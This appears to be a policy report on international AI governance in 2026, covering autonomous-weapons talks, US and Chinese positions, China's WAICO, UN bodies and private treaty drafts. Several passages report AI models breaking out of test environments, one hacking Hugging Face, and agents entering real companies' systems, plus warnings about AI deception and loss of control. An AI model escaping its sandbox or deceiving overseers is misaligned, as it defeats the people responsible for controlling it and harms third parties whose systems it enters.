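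| Switching a weapon off | States should ensure timely deactivation or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | States should make deactivation possible where feasible |
| Responsibility | People and states cannot transfer it to machines | Same principle |

The description could still be useful. It would cover a drone that an officer sends to attack any tank it finds in a valley, but not a missile fired at a particular tank at a moment the officer chooses. The experts have therefore settled, at least for now, a question that governments had often cited as an obstacle.

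The bans fared worse. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said the experts had confirmed only general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on the substance of prohibitions or restrictions. The ICRC still wants a protocol to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. None of the drafts has become law, and the mandate does not require the experts to follow any of them. Even so, Thöni expected the next stage to involve working out which weapons states could forbid and which they could regulate, so the two-tier structure may return.

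The decision was a setback for António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. In 2024 he called machines with the power to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026 that would ban weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate the rest. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the November outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Three days later, Guterres again urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument and called for common baselines for frontier AI in the same speech, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

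### What the talks suggest about frontier AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that major powers will restrict a military technology they expect to need, and the Geneva talks support that view. The United States opposed binding rules even on a much narrower subject. China's position is less clear. In September it supported further development of rules within the CCW and a new mandate acceptable to everyone, but it abstained in October.

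The consensus rule explains some of the delay, but a treaty on frontier AI does not have to copy it. MIRI's longer draft gives a veto to two founding members instead of to 128 states. States can also negotiate outside a deadlocked forum, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. Those treaties still led many other countries to destroy their stocks, but an ASI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the world's frontier AI training.

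The weapons talks are not a test of the private drafts. An army that buys an autonomous drone expects to control it, so the talks do not show how governments would respond to MIRI's warning that nobody could control a superintelligence.

The talks also have not tested inspections like those in MIRI's drafts. Software may determine whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire, so two identical-looking drones could fall under different rules, and an update could change which rules apply. A cap on AI training would be more practical to verify because inspectors could monitor data centres, but it would require more intrusion than states have considered in Geneva.

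The experts agreed on a description of the weapons but left the legal status of their text open. Governments could likewise agree on what "superintelligence" or "unacceptable risk" means before deciding whether to accept binding limits. They would need to protect the agreed wording better than the CCW did, because states that opposed a treaty could help weaken the text before anyone had committed to it.

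## How the United States and China have responded

In Geneva, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, while China avoided taking a clear position. The White House has also repeatedly rejected international control of AI in general since September 2025. China says it wants international governance of AI and has founded an organisation to pursue it, but the organisation's stated aims do not include limits on the most advanced models.

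### The American rejection

On 24 September 2025 the UN Security Council debated AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

Kratsios based his argument partly on sovereignty, contrasting "bureaucratic management" with "the independence and sovereignty of nations", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that the Americans also argued that the UN was not the place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies.

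Competition was another reason. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, links the speech to a July 2025 executive order on AI exports. The order is meant to keep the United States dominant by getting other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. The administration therefore does not object to common standards if they are American and other countries accept them by buying American products.

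Kratsios also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", which is his most damaging objection for the private drafts. Drafters can answer the complaint about the UN by choosing another institution, but a government that does not believe in the danger has no reason to accept a cap on training under any institution. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any future global agreement on AI disasters.

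Kratsios took the same position in February 2026, saying in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that rules for specific sectors and uses would best encourage adoption. The argument is reasonable for medical software or hiring tools, because hospitals and labour laws differ between countries. It is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because the damage could spread to countries whose voters had no say in the local rules.

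The same month, the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel only studies AI's impacts and risks, so the United States evidently also objects to UN bodies that cannot regulate AI companies.

### Trump at the General Assembly

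On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). Like Kratsios, he rejected the idea of an international regime. His statement applies to all the private drafts but does not address the provisions of any of them.

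His main reason was economic. He said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He also compared people who warn about AI to people who warned about global warming, whose predictions of disaster he said were wrong. Even if he were right about those predictions, that would not show whether engineers can control advanced AI. But the comparison suggests that he puts an AI treaty in the same political category as the Paris climate agreement, which he has left twice.

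Trump accepts government power over AI companies. He promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that month, he had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" in a social media post, while claiming "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). He disagrees with the drafters about who should hold that power and how dangerous AI is.

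In the same speech, Trump announced "super intelligence" as the new official name for artificial intelligence, and Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reports that American documents will use it. MIRI's drafts use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system able to destroy humanity, but in an American document the word could now mean a chatbot. The Vienna Convention lets parties give a term a special meaning, so a treaty with its own definition, like MIRI's, would avoid this confusion. A short joint statement without definitions could mislead people, because an American promise to control "super intelligence" might cover only ordinary AI.

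Shortly before the Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Roytburg reports that neither the United States nor China supported the call.

### China's new organisation

China's official position is more favourable to international rules. In October 2023, its Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He presented it as a way to make AI development and governance more open, inclusive and equitable, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

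On 16 July 2026, less than a year after the proposal, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding treaty in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among them. Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania.

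China's legislature approved ratification of the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) on 6 November. The one-sentence decision, given in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), contains no reservation. Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, as Cao and Sun report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). He added that China was still setting the organisation up.

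The Council of Europe convention had only one ratification by October 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature. China's speed shows that a major power can join an AI treaty quickly when it wants to. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, explains the speed by saying AI governance cannot wait and developing countries are badly under-represented in it. It must also have helped that China designed the organisation and will host it.

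WAICO's duties seem light compared with those in the private drafts. The agreement's general aim is to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives, along with safe and trustworthy AI. None of these stated aims would stop a company from training a larger model. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

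The Foreign Ministry spokesman said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for countries of the Global South. Xi Jinping had already promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. These benefits are more concrete than those in MIRI's draft or the compute cap treaty, and they help to explain why 37 other governments signed a text that the United States had no part in.

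Villalobos and Maas imagined a split between a Chinese-backed treaty on sharing AI's benefits and an American-led treaty on safety. WAICO fits the Chinese half, but the United States has shown no interest in leading a safety treaty. WAICO therefore faces no American rival, and there is no American proposal with which it might later merge.

### Whether WAICO belongs to the UN system

China presents WAICO as compatible with its preference for the UN. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. China Economic Review, citing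 the Chinese business magazine Caixin, instead calls it a push to shape governance outside the UN system.

Both descriptions can be true. The North Atlantic Treaty also affirms the purposes of the UN Charter, but NATO is not a UN agency. WAICO could later sign a cooperation agreement with the UN, as the IAEA did. Until then, China can support UN talks while running an organisation whose founding terms it drafted and whose members it invited, which gives it a forum of its own if the UN talks stall.

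Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, sees WAICO as part of a contest between the United States and China that reminds him of the Cold War. He considers it "no small feat" to become the country that sets the world's norms for AI. The American export programme and WAICO both look like attempts to win that contest, the first through sales to other countries and the second by having them join as members. A treaty that froze training would do little to help either government win, because both want to offer other countries more AI.

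### A lawyer's design for the organisation

Jianyun Huang, a researcher at Sun Yat-sen University's law school in China, makes the most detailed legal case for a WAICO in *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Völkerrechtsblog published the article eight days after the signing, but Huang treats WAICO as a proposal and does not analyse the signed agreement.

Huang compares four ways to organise international work on AI. States can create an intergovernmental body with treaty powers, like the IAEA. Experts can set standards, as they do in telecommunications. Campaign groups can press for change. Countries can also pool money for a joint project, such as the CERN physics laboratory. Huang prefers the intergovernmental body because only states can create binding duties, but he would add features of the other three.

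Huang's example of expert standards is the International Civil Aviation Organization. Under Article 38 of its founding convention, a state that departs from an aviation standard must notify the organisation of the difference. Huang thinks this openness did more than sanctions to create a habit of compliance. Applied to AI, the rule might let a government skip an agreed safety test if it disclosed this publicly. That would suit countries that guard their sovereignty, but it would be a poor way to prevent a catastrophe. Airlines have a strong reason to meet common standards because other countries can refuse to let their aircraft land, while a dangerous model could do harm in countries that never let it in.

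Huang's organisation would start with a framework convention and add protocols later. It would set binding standards for high-risk AI, including safety tests, and monitor whether states met them. Separate protocols would create a shared pool of computing power and a facility for evaluating frontier models. Every state would have an equal position in the plenary, which he expects to give the Global South more influence.

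This plan is closer to the outline by Cass-Beggs and colleagues than to MIRI's drafts. Unlike MIRI's longer draft, it would exclude military AI, which Huang leaves to other treaties. An evaluation facility limited to civilian models could miss a dangerous military one.

Equal voting is another obstacle for Washington. Huang sees it as protection against domination by technologically advanced countries, but to an American negotiator it would mean that countries without frontier AI could outvote the country that leads in it. His argument helps in judging what WAICO might become, though the signed agreement's stated aims are much more modest than his proposal.

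### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

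The essay's title translates as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* Its warning resembles the reasoning behind MIRI's drafts and contrasts sharply with Kratsios's remark about an ideological fixation. The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials, so publication there suggests that the leadership takes the subject seriously.

If the Chinese government is worried about losing control of AI, it could limit its own companies, seek a deal with the United States, or build better safeguards while continuing to compete. The draft treaties depend on China seeking a deal. Salib's warning that Beijing would refuse to stay permanently in second place still applies, because a government can fear a technology and also fear falling behind in it.

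### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump attacked international oversight but accepted bilateral talks with China on AI in the same month. He and Xi met and discussed AI within days of his General Assembly speech, and the United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The administration evidently sees a difference between an international body and a deal between two governments.

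The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

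| Subject | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | American announcement | Any limit on AI |
| Incident channel, September | American announcement | A treaty duty to report |
| Human control of AI, November | China's account of the talks | A test of what counts as control |
| Joint guardrails, November | Trump's remarks | Any description of the guardrails |
| People in military decisions, November | Bessent's remarks | A written text |

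Spoken promises sometimes bind states. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had committed itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, partly because its president had said so at a press conference. The UN's International Law Commission later concluded that such a declaration creates duties only if it is clear and specific. Trump's remark about guardrails would fail this test because, unlike France, he named no activity that would end.

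Bessent's statement is clearer, but he was reporting what two leaders had agreed rather than making a promise himself, and a treasury secretary would not normally have authority to commit the armed forces. A better precedent is the November 2024 meeting at which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. Bessent's version would cover far more weapons, but without matching texts from both governments, either could later deny it or read it narrowly.

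The incident channel may prove more useful than the broader statements. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might start a war, and eight months later they signed their first agreement to limit nuclear arms. But a channel works only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

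Officials would also have to decide what to report. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. A strict rule might require Washington to tell Beijing about a similar case within hours, while a loose one would let it wait for the company to publish a blog post. If the two governments agreed on a list of reportable events, those events could later trigger a slowdown that the Center for American Progress suggested.

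### What this means for drafts that need both countries

The American objections apply more to some drafts than others. MIRI's tentative draft looks most like the "centralized control" that Kratsios rejected, because its council could outvote the United States. The compute cap treaty is open to a similar objection because it involves a UN depositary and a future international agency.

MIRI's longer draft does better because it gives the United States a veto over the council's decisions. An American president could describe it as a deal with China that other countries may join. It would still place foreign inspectors in American data centres and give Beijing a veto over large American training runs. These terms are hard to reconcile with Kratsios's case for sovereignty, even if no UN official is involved.

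The Conditional AI Safety Treaty fits the demand for local governance best, because it relies on national safety institutes. But a finding of unacceptable risk would oblige the United States to pause a company's work, and Trump has said he will not stifle growth. An American institute could avoid that conflict by setting a lenient standard for acceptable risk, but China would then have little reason to trust its findings.

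China may be easier than the United States to bring into negotiations, because it has accepted the idea of an AI treaty and speaks more openly about losing control of AI. But WAICO promises its members wider access to AI, while MIRI's longer draft would let the United States and China jointly decide which countries may train a large model. China would have to explain that arrangement to 37 governments it had just invited into WAICO, which is based on "extensive consultation". The drafters could make this easier by adding a firm duty to share the benefits of approved models.

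The Shenzhen phrase "always under human control" would fit in the preamble of any of the drafts, but it would not replace their limits. An inspector can check whether a training run used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas either government could claim that its largest models were under human control, and might believe it until a model escaped.

MIRI's slower route begins with a joint US-Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The guardrails that Trump mentioned could include such a promise, which would not require either country to slow down. If both governments published it in identical words, it would go further than anything known to have come out of the 2026 talks. A cap on training would be a much larger step, because Trump would have to give up his stated objection to slowing AI, and a formal treaty would then need the Senate's consent.

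## What the UN Secretary-General and UN bodies have said

American officials have aimed much of their criticism of global AI governance at the UN, but its Secretary-General cannot impose rules on any government. António Guterres, who leaves the post on 31 December 2026 after ten years, has spent much of the last three years asking governments to agree on AI rules themselves.

The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer. He can argue for a treaty, report to the General Assembly, invite governments to a meeting and warn the Security Council about a threat to peace, but only states can vote on a resolution, negotiate a treaty or join one. He can call a special session of the General Assembly only if the Security Council or a majority of the UN's 193 members asks for it, so without the Council's support he would need requests from 97 governments.

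Guterres wanted a UN scientific panel on AI, and governments promised one in paragraph 56 of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024 that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, quotes in a presentation. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. At the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told reporters that he had submitted 40 names for the Assembly's consideration. The Assembly approved them over American objections. A majority of states in the Assembly could also adopt an AI treaty despite objections, but the treaty would not bind a state that refused to ratify it.

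### From a nuclear-style agency to a small office

In June 2023 Guterres told reporters he was favourable to the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, but that only member states could create one. A month later he told the Security Council he welcomed calls for a new UN body, and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research. Of these, only the IAEA would be much help as a model for enforcing a cap on AI training.

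At the Bletchley summit on 2 November 2023, Guterres argued that global oversight of AI should follow the principles of the UN Charter, according to UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). In extracts from the speech in the Daily Tribune's *UN principles and AI safety* (2023), he counted more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI, which had much in common, including the idea that people should be able to shut AI systems down. He warned of gaps without global oversight, but asked governments for "a sustained, structured conversation" and a common strategy, a much smaller request than an agency.

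By then he had appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI to work out what the UN should do. In an interim report that December, its members said they could not rule out a need for legally binding global norms and enforcement. Their final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), gives a majority view, and no member had to endorse every point.

The members decided against recommending a new agency at that stage. They thought the main difficulty was that existing efforts did not add up to a global system. According to the United Nations report, governments, companies and other organisations had adopted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, but none was truly global. Whole regions were left out of the discussions, initiatives were poorly coordinated, and too little of what people agreed was put into practice. An inspectorate would not have solved most of these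 problems. The members proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund for developing countries and several other measures, with a small AI office at the UN to help run them.

The members wrote that states might still need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. This condition is sensible, but they did not say how serious the risks would have to be or who would decide. Guterres called runaway AI an existential threat in September 2026, and President Trump called the same threat a hoax that month, so the two would probably disagree about whether the condition has been met.

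In a United Nations press release, Guterres said that he fully supported the recommendations, which were more modest than the agency he had favoured a year earlier.

### What the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue can do

The General Assembly set up the scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution. The panel's experts serve three-year terms and produce assessments, according to Geo News' *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI* (2025). They may update the Assembly up to twice a year, the Assembly's president told governments in a United Nations briefing. Their reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel could therefore assess the evidence that AI systems might escape human control, but recommending a particular cap on training would exceed its remit. It has no power to inspect companies.

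The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Guterres introduced its preliminary report at a press conference on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). According to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026), the panel warned about harm to users' mental health, destructive uses of AI and "challenges associated with controlling the technology".

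That last phrase is milder than the warnings that motivate the private drafts, and the panel's membership may explain why. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for former presidents of the General Assembly, quotes Bengio as saying that the panel had no working group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. One group studied misalignment and related safety issues. But Bengio said that most members worried more about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and he expected them to mention deception by AI without mentioning that it could lead to a loss of control. Both academics and members with links to industry had resisted the more hypothetical subjects.

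A clear warning from scientists chosen from every region would be harder for sceptical governments to dismiss than one from a campaign group. So far the panel has given the drafters only limited help.

A brief that the panel published on 22 November may be more useful to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which relies on national safety institutes to judge whether a model is too risky. The brief emphasised the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If a model can pass a test in English but fail it in another language, the institutes' judgments would be more reliable with many countries taking part, not only the United States and China.

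The Global Dialogue gives every government a chance to speak. Guterres called it the world's principal venue for collective focus on AI when he launched it in September 2025 (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*). Geneva hosted the two-day first session in July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend the Dialogue to produce a treaty, and that it covers only civilian AI. A frontier model trained for an army would fall outside its scope, although the private drafts would cover it.

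### Guterres in Geneva

In his opening speech on 6 July, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, the Secretary-General asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Governments would need both to carry out most of the private treaty drafts, because inspectors have to know what to measure and what result is acceptable. He did not propose a limit on training, a power to pause development or a new agency.

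His most detailed proposal was a child-safety pledge by AI companies. Companies would test any system that a child could reach, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and make it connect a child in crisis with a person who can help. He also wanted people to make the final decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, and asked companies to disclose how much carbon, water and land their systems use. Companies can accept the proposals on children and the environment more easily than a training cap, because they can comply and keep building larger models.

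Guterres does not oppose AI development in general. In Shanghai later that month, he called AI "humanity's greatest opportunity in the 21st century", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In Geneva he said it could compress decades of development into years. He also proposed a global fund to help poorer countries obtain AI skills, data and computing power. A treaty that restricted computing power and gave poorer countries nothing in return would conflict with this goal, and the private drafts offer them few firm benefits.

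### The slowdown debate and the Bridgetown appeal

On 16 September 2026, four days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown, Guterres gave his most direct answer to a specific proposal. He told reporters that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He added that if the dangers grow so serious that development ought to slow, slowing it will take "more than good intentions".

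The drafters make much the same argument, but Guterres did not conclude that governments should negotiate a binding treaty. He wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. He also supported an international summit of governments, companies, scientists and civil society "at the right moment", but said there was no time to prepare one for the following week's General Assembly.

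MIRI's longer draft also starts with the leading AI powers, but it would give the United States and China permanent control over the agreement. Guterres has complained that most countries have no say in AI, so he would probably find it hard to endorse a council with two members.

In his last General Assembly address, on 22 September, Guterres called for curbs on AI, according to CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). Speaking there the same day, Trump rejected international control of AI. Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this would require developers to stop whenever safety research fell behind, and some AI researchers think it already has.

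On 23 November, at the close of the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, the Secretary-General asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also told reporters that the summit was calling on states to "begin discussions" on such a framework. In a speech to the Security Council the next day, he spoke of "working toward" one, Xinhua reported. None of these statements turned the principle into a rule, and a government that wanted to delay could hold a first meeting in 2027 and say it had done what the summit asked.

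The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also support countries that could not otherwise apply these measures. Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposes similar evaluation, but it would oblige a state to pause a model that failed. Guterres did not say what should happen to such a model.

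He also did not ask for the framework to be legally binding. In the Security Council speech he demanded a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, so the omission was probably deliberate. He may have thought states were not ready for binding rules on frontier AI. His description of the framework as "principles-based" suggests soft law, although a framework convention could also begin with principles.

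Agence France-Presse, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. That is too pessimistic about a non-binding framework, which a majority of the General Assembly could adopt without American consent. But such a framework would have little effect on the companies developing the most advanced AI unless the American and Chinese governments applied it.

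Smaller countries may have another option. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and co-host of the summit, said that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. A group of countries could require the switch in their contracts without a treaty, as long as the companies still wanted their business. The switch would help if a model running a bank's systems malfunctioned, but not if an AI running in another country attacked the bank.

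### Whether he has answered any of the drafts

Guterres does not appear to have commented publicly on any of the six private drafts. His spokesperson takes questions from reporters almost every working day, so a brief remark about one of the drafts could have been missed. The closest known equivalent is his comments on the slowdown Amodei proposed, which was a policy rather than a treaty text.

His silence is probably weak evidence of the drafts' quality. A Secretary-General who endorsed a text before any state had sponsored it would risk making it look like the UN's own plan, and the United States already objects to UN involvement. A state could change his situation by submitting a draft to the General Assembly, which could then ask him to collect governments' views on it. He published such a collection on autonomous weapons in 2024.

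### The proposal for a UN convention on general AI

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an advisory group of the Assembly's former presidents, has explicitly called for a treaty. At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, its members called for a panel of experts on AGI. In their declaration, which dw2 (2025) quotes in the blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI*, they said that existing initiatives such as the Council of Europe convention had focused more on narrower forms of AI.

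Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a network that studies the future, chaired the panel. Its members included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue and José Jaime Villalobos, the legal scholar who favours a hybrid framework convention. They published their report in May 2025 and warned that AGI could arrive within the decade, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

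They wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session and agree to four things there. Glenn (2025), in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, lists them:

- An observatory would follow AGI research and give governments early warnings.
- A certification system would check whether AGI was secure, under control and free of deceptive behaviour.
- A UN framework convention would set shared objectives, with "flexible protocols" to manage risks and share benefits fairly.
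- A study would examine whether a UN agency for AGI was feasible.

The proposal for a convention is only an outline, so lawyers have no articles to assess. It resembles the plan by Cass-Beggs and colleagues and shares its main weakness, that the protocols might never follow. Like the Advisory Body, the experts did not recommend an agency. They considered AGI far more complex to manage than nuclear technology, but wanted governments to begin studying an agency immediately instead of waiting for the risks to grow.

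The panel submitted its report to the Assembly's president, and the Millennium Project said discussions about implementing it were under way. Glenn reports that people discussed it at a dinner for Annalena Baerbock, the president who took office in September 2025. Angelica's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* describes an open letter that also asked an Assembly president for a session on AGI. But a president cannot call a special session alone, and in May 2026 Glenn was still looking for member states to request one. No government appears to have formally proposed the convention.

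In slides from May, Glenn also mentions a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI that the Future of Life Institute was developing under Villalobos. Private drafters have so far had little help from lawyers, so a draft led by a specialist in international law could avoid some of the earlier problems, though it would still need a state to sponsor it.

### The next Secretary-General

As of 4 December 2026, the UN had not chosen a successor to Guterres. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. A candidate needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the leading candidates' results in the informal vote of 30 November.

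| Candidate | In favour | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General* compares some candidates' views. Its author runs a company that develops AI tools for diplomats and is more interested in how the UN could use AI than in treaties. Grynspan, who runs UNCTAD, fears that AI will widen the gap between countries unless governance keeps up, a position close to Guterres's. Grossi runs the IAEA, the model for many proposed AI agencies, but he has said relatively little about governing AI and calls the technology "in and by itself neutral". Michelle Bachelet, also in the comparison, called in 2021 for a moratorium on AI systems that threaten human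 rights. The article does not cover Nusseibeh or Rodrigues-Birkett, and it does not report that any candidate supports a treaty to limit frontier AI.

Candidates to succeed Guterres have a reason to be cautious, because the United States can veto any of them and has rejected global governance of AI. Guterres said he would advise his successor that humanity must control AI properly to "maintain control of our world". Some diplomats expect one of his deputies to run the UN temporarily from January if the Security Council remains divided. By then, governments will have less than eleven months left of the year he gave them to develop the framework.

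## What other governments and legislators have taken up

Guterres gave governments a year to develop a framework, and they could borrow wording from the private drafts, with or without credit. The scale below ranks the ways of using a draft from most to least official.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | States accept the text as a treaty | The Council of Europe convention, which governments wrote themselves |
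| Negotiated on | Delegates bargain over the text | The chair's draft on autonomous weapons |
| Cited by name | An official document names the draft | The model convention on nuclear weapons that Costa Rica sent to the UN |
| Similar without credit | An official text shares unusual wording or provisions with the draft | A government proposal that repeats a draft's definition without mentioning its authors |
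| Ignored | Officials knew of the draft and made no use of it | Rarely provable, since officials seldom list what they have read |

Two texts may agree because one drafter copied the other, because both used an older source, or because both drafters were reacting to the same events. Shared events are a likely explanation in 2026, when someone who had never heard of MIRI could have reached much the same conclusions from the news. AI agents broke out of test environments that summer and entered real companies' systems. The American senator Bernie Sanders referred to one of these cases, the attack on Hugging Face, when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Britain's AI minister and a group of national leaders cited similar incidents that month.

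### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, the day before Trump and Guterres addressed the General Assembly, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, as the first signatories. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa also signed, and the statement remained open for others to sign. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

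The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols that require testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution.

The leaders addressed that request to companies, so "mandatory" is less forceful than it sounds. A company can make tests compulsory for its own staff, but only governments could make them compulsory for rival companies, and the signatories did not promise to pass such a law.

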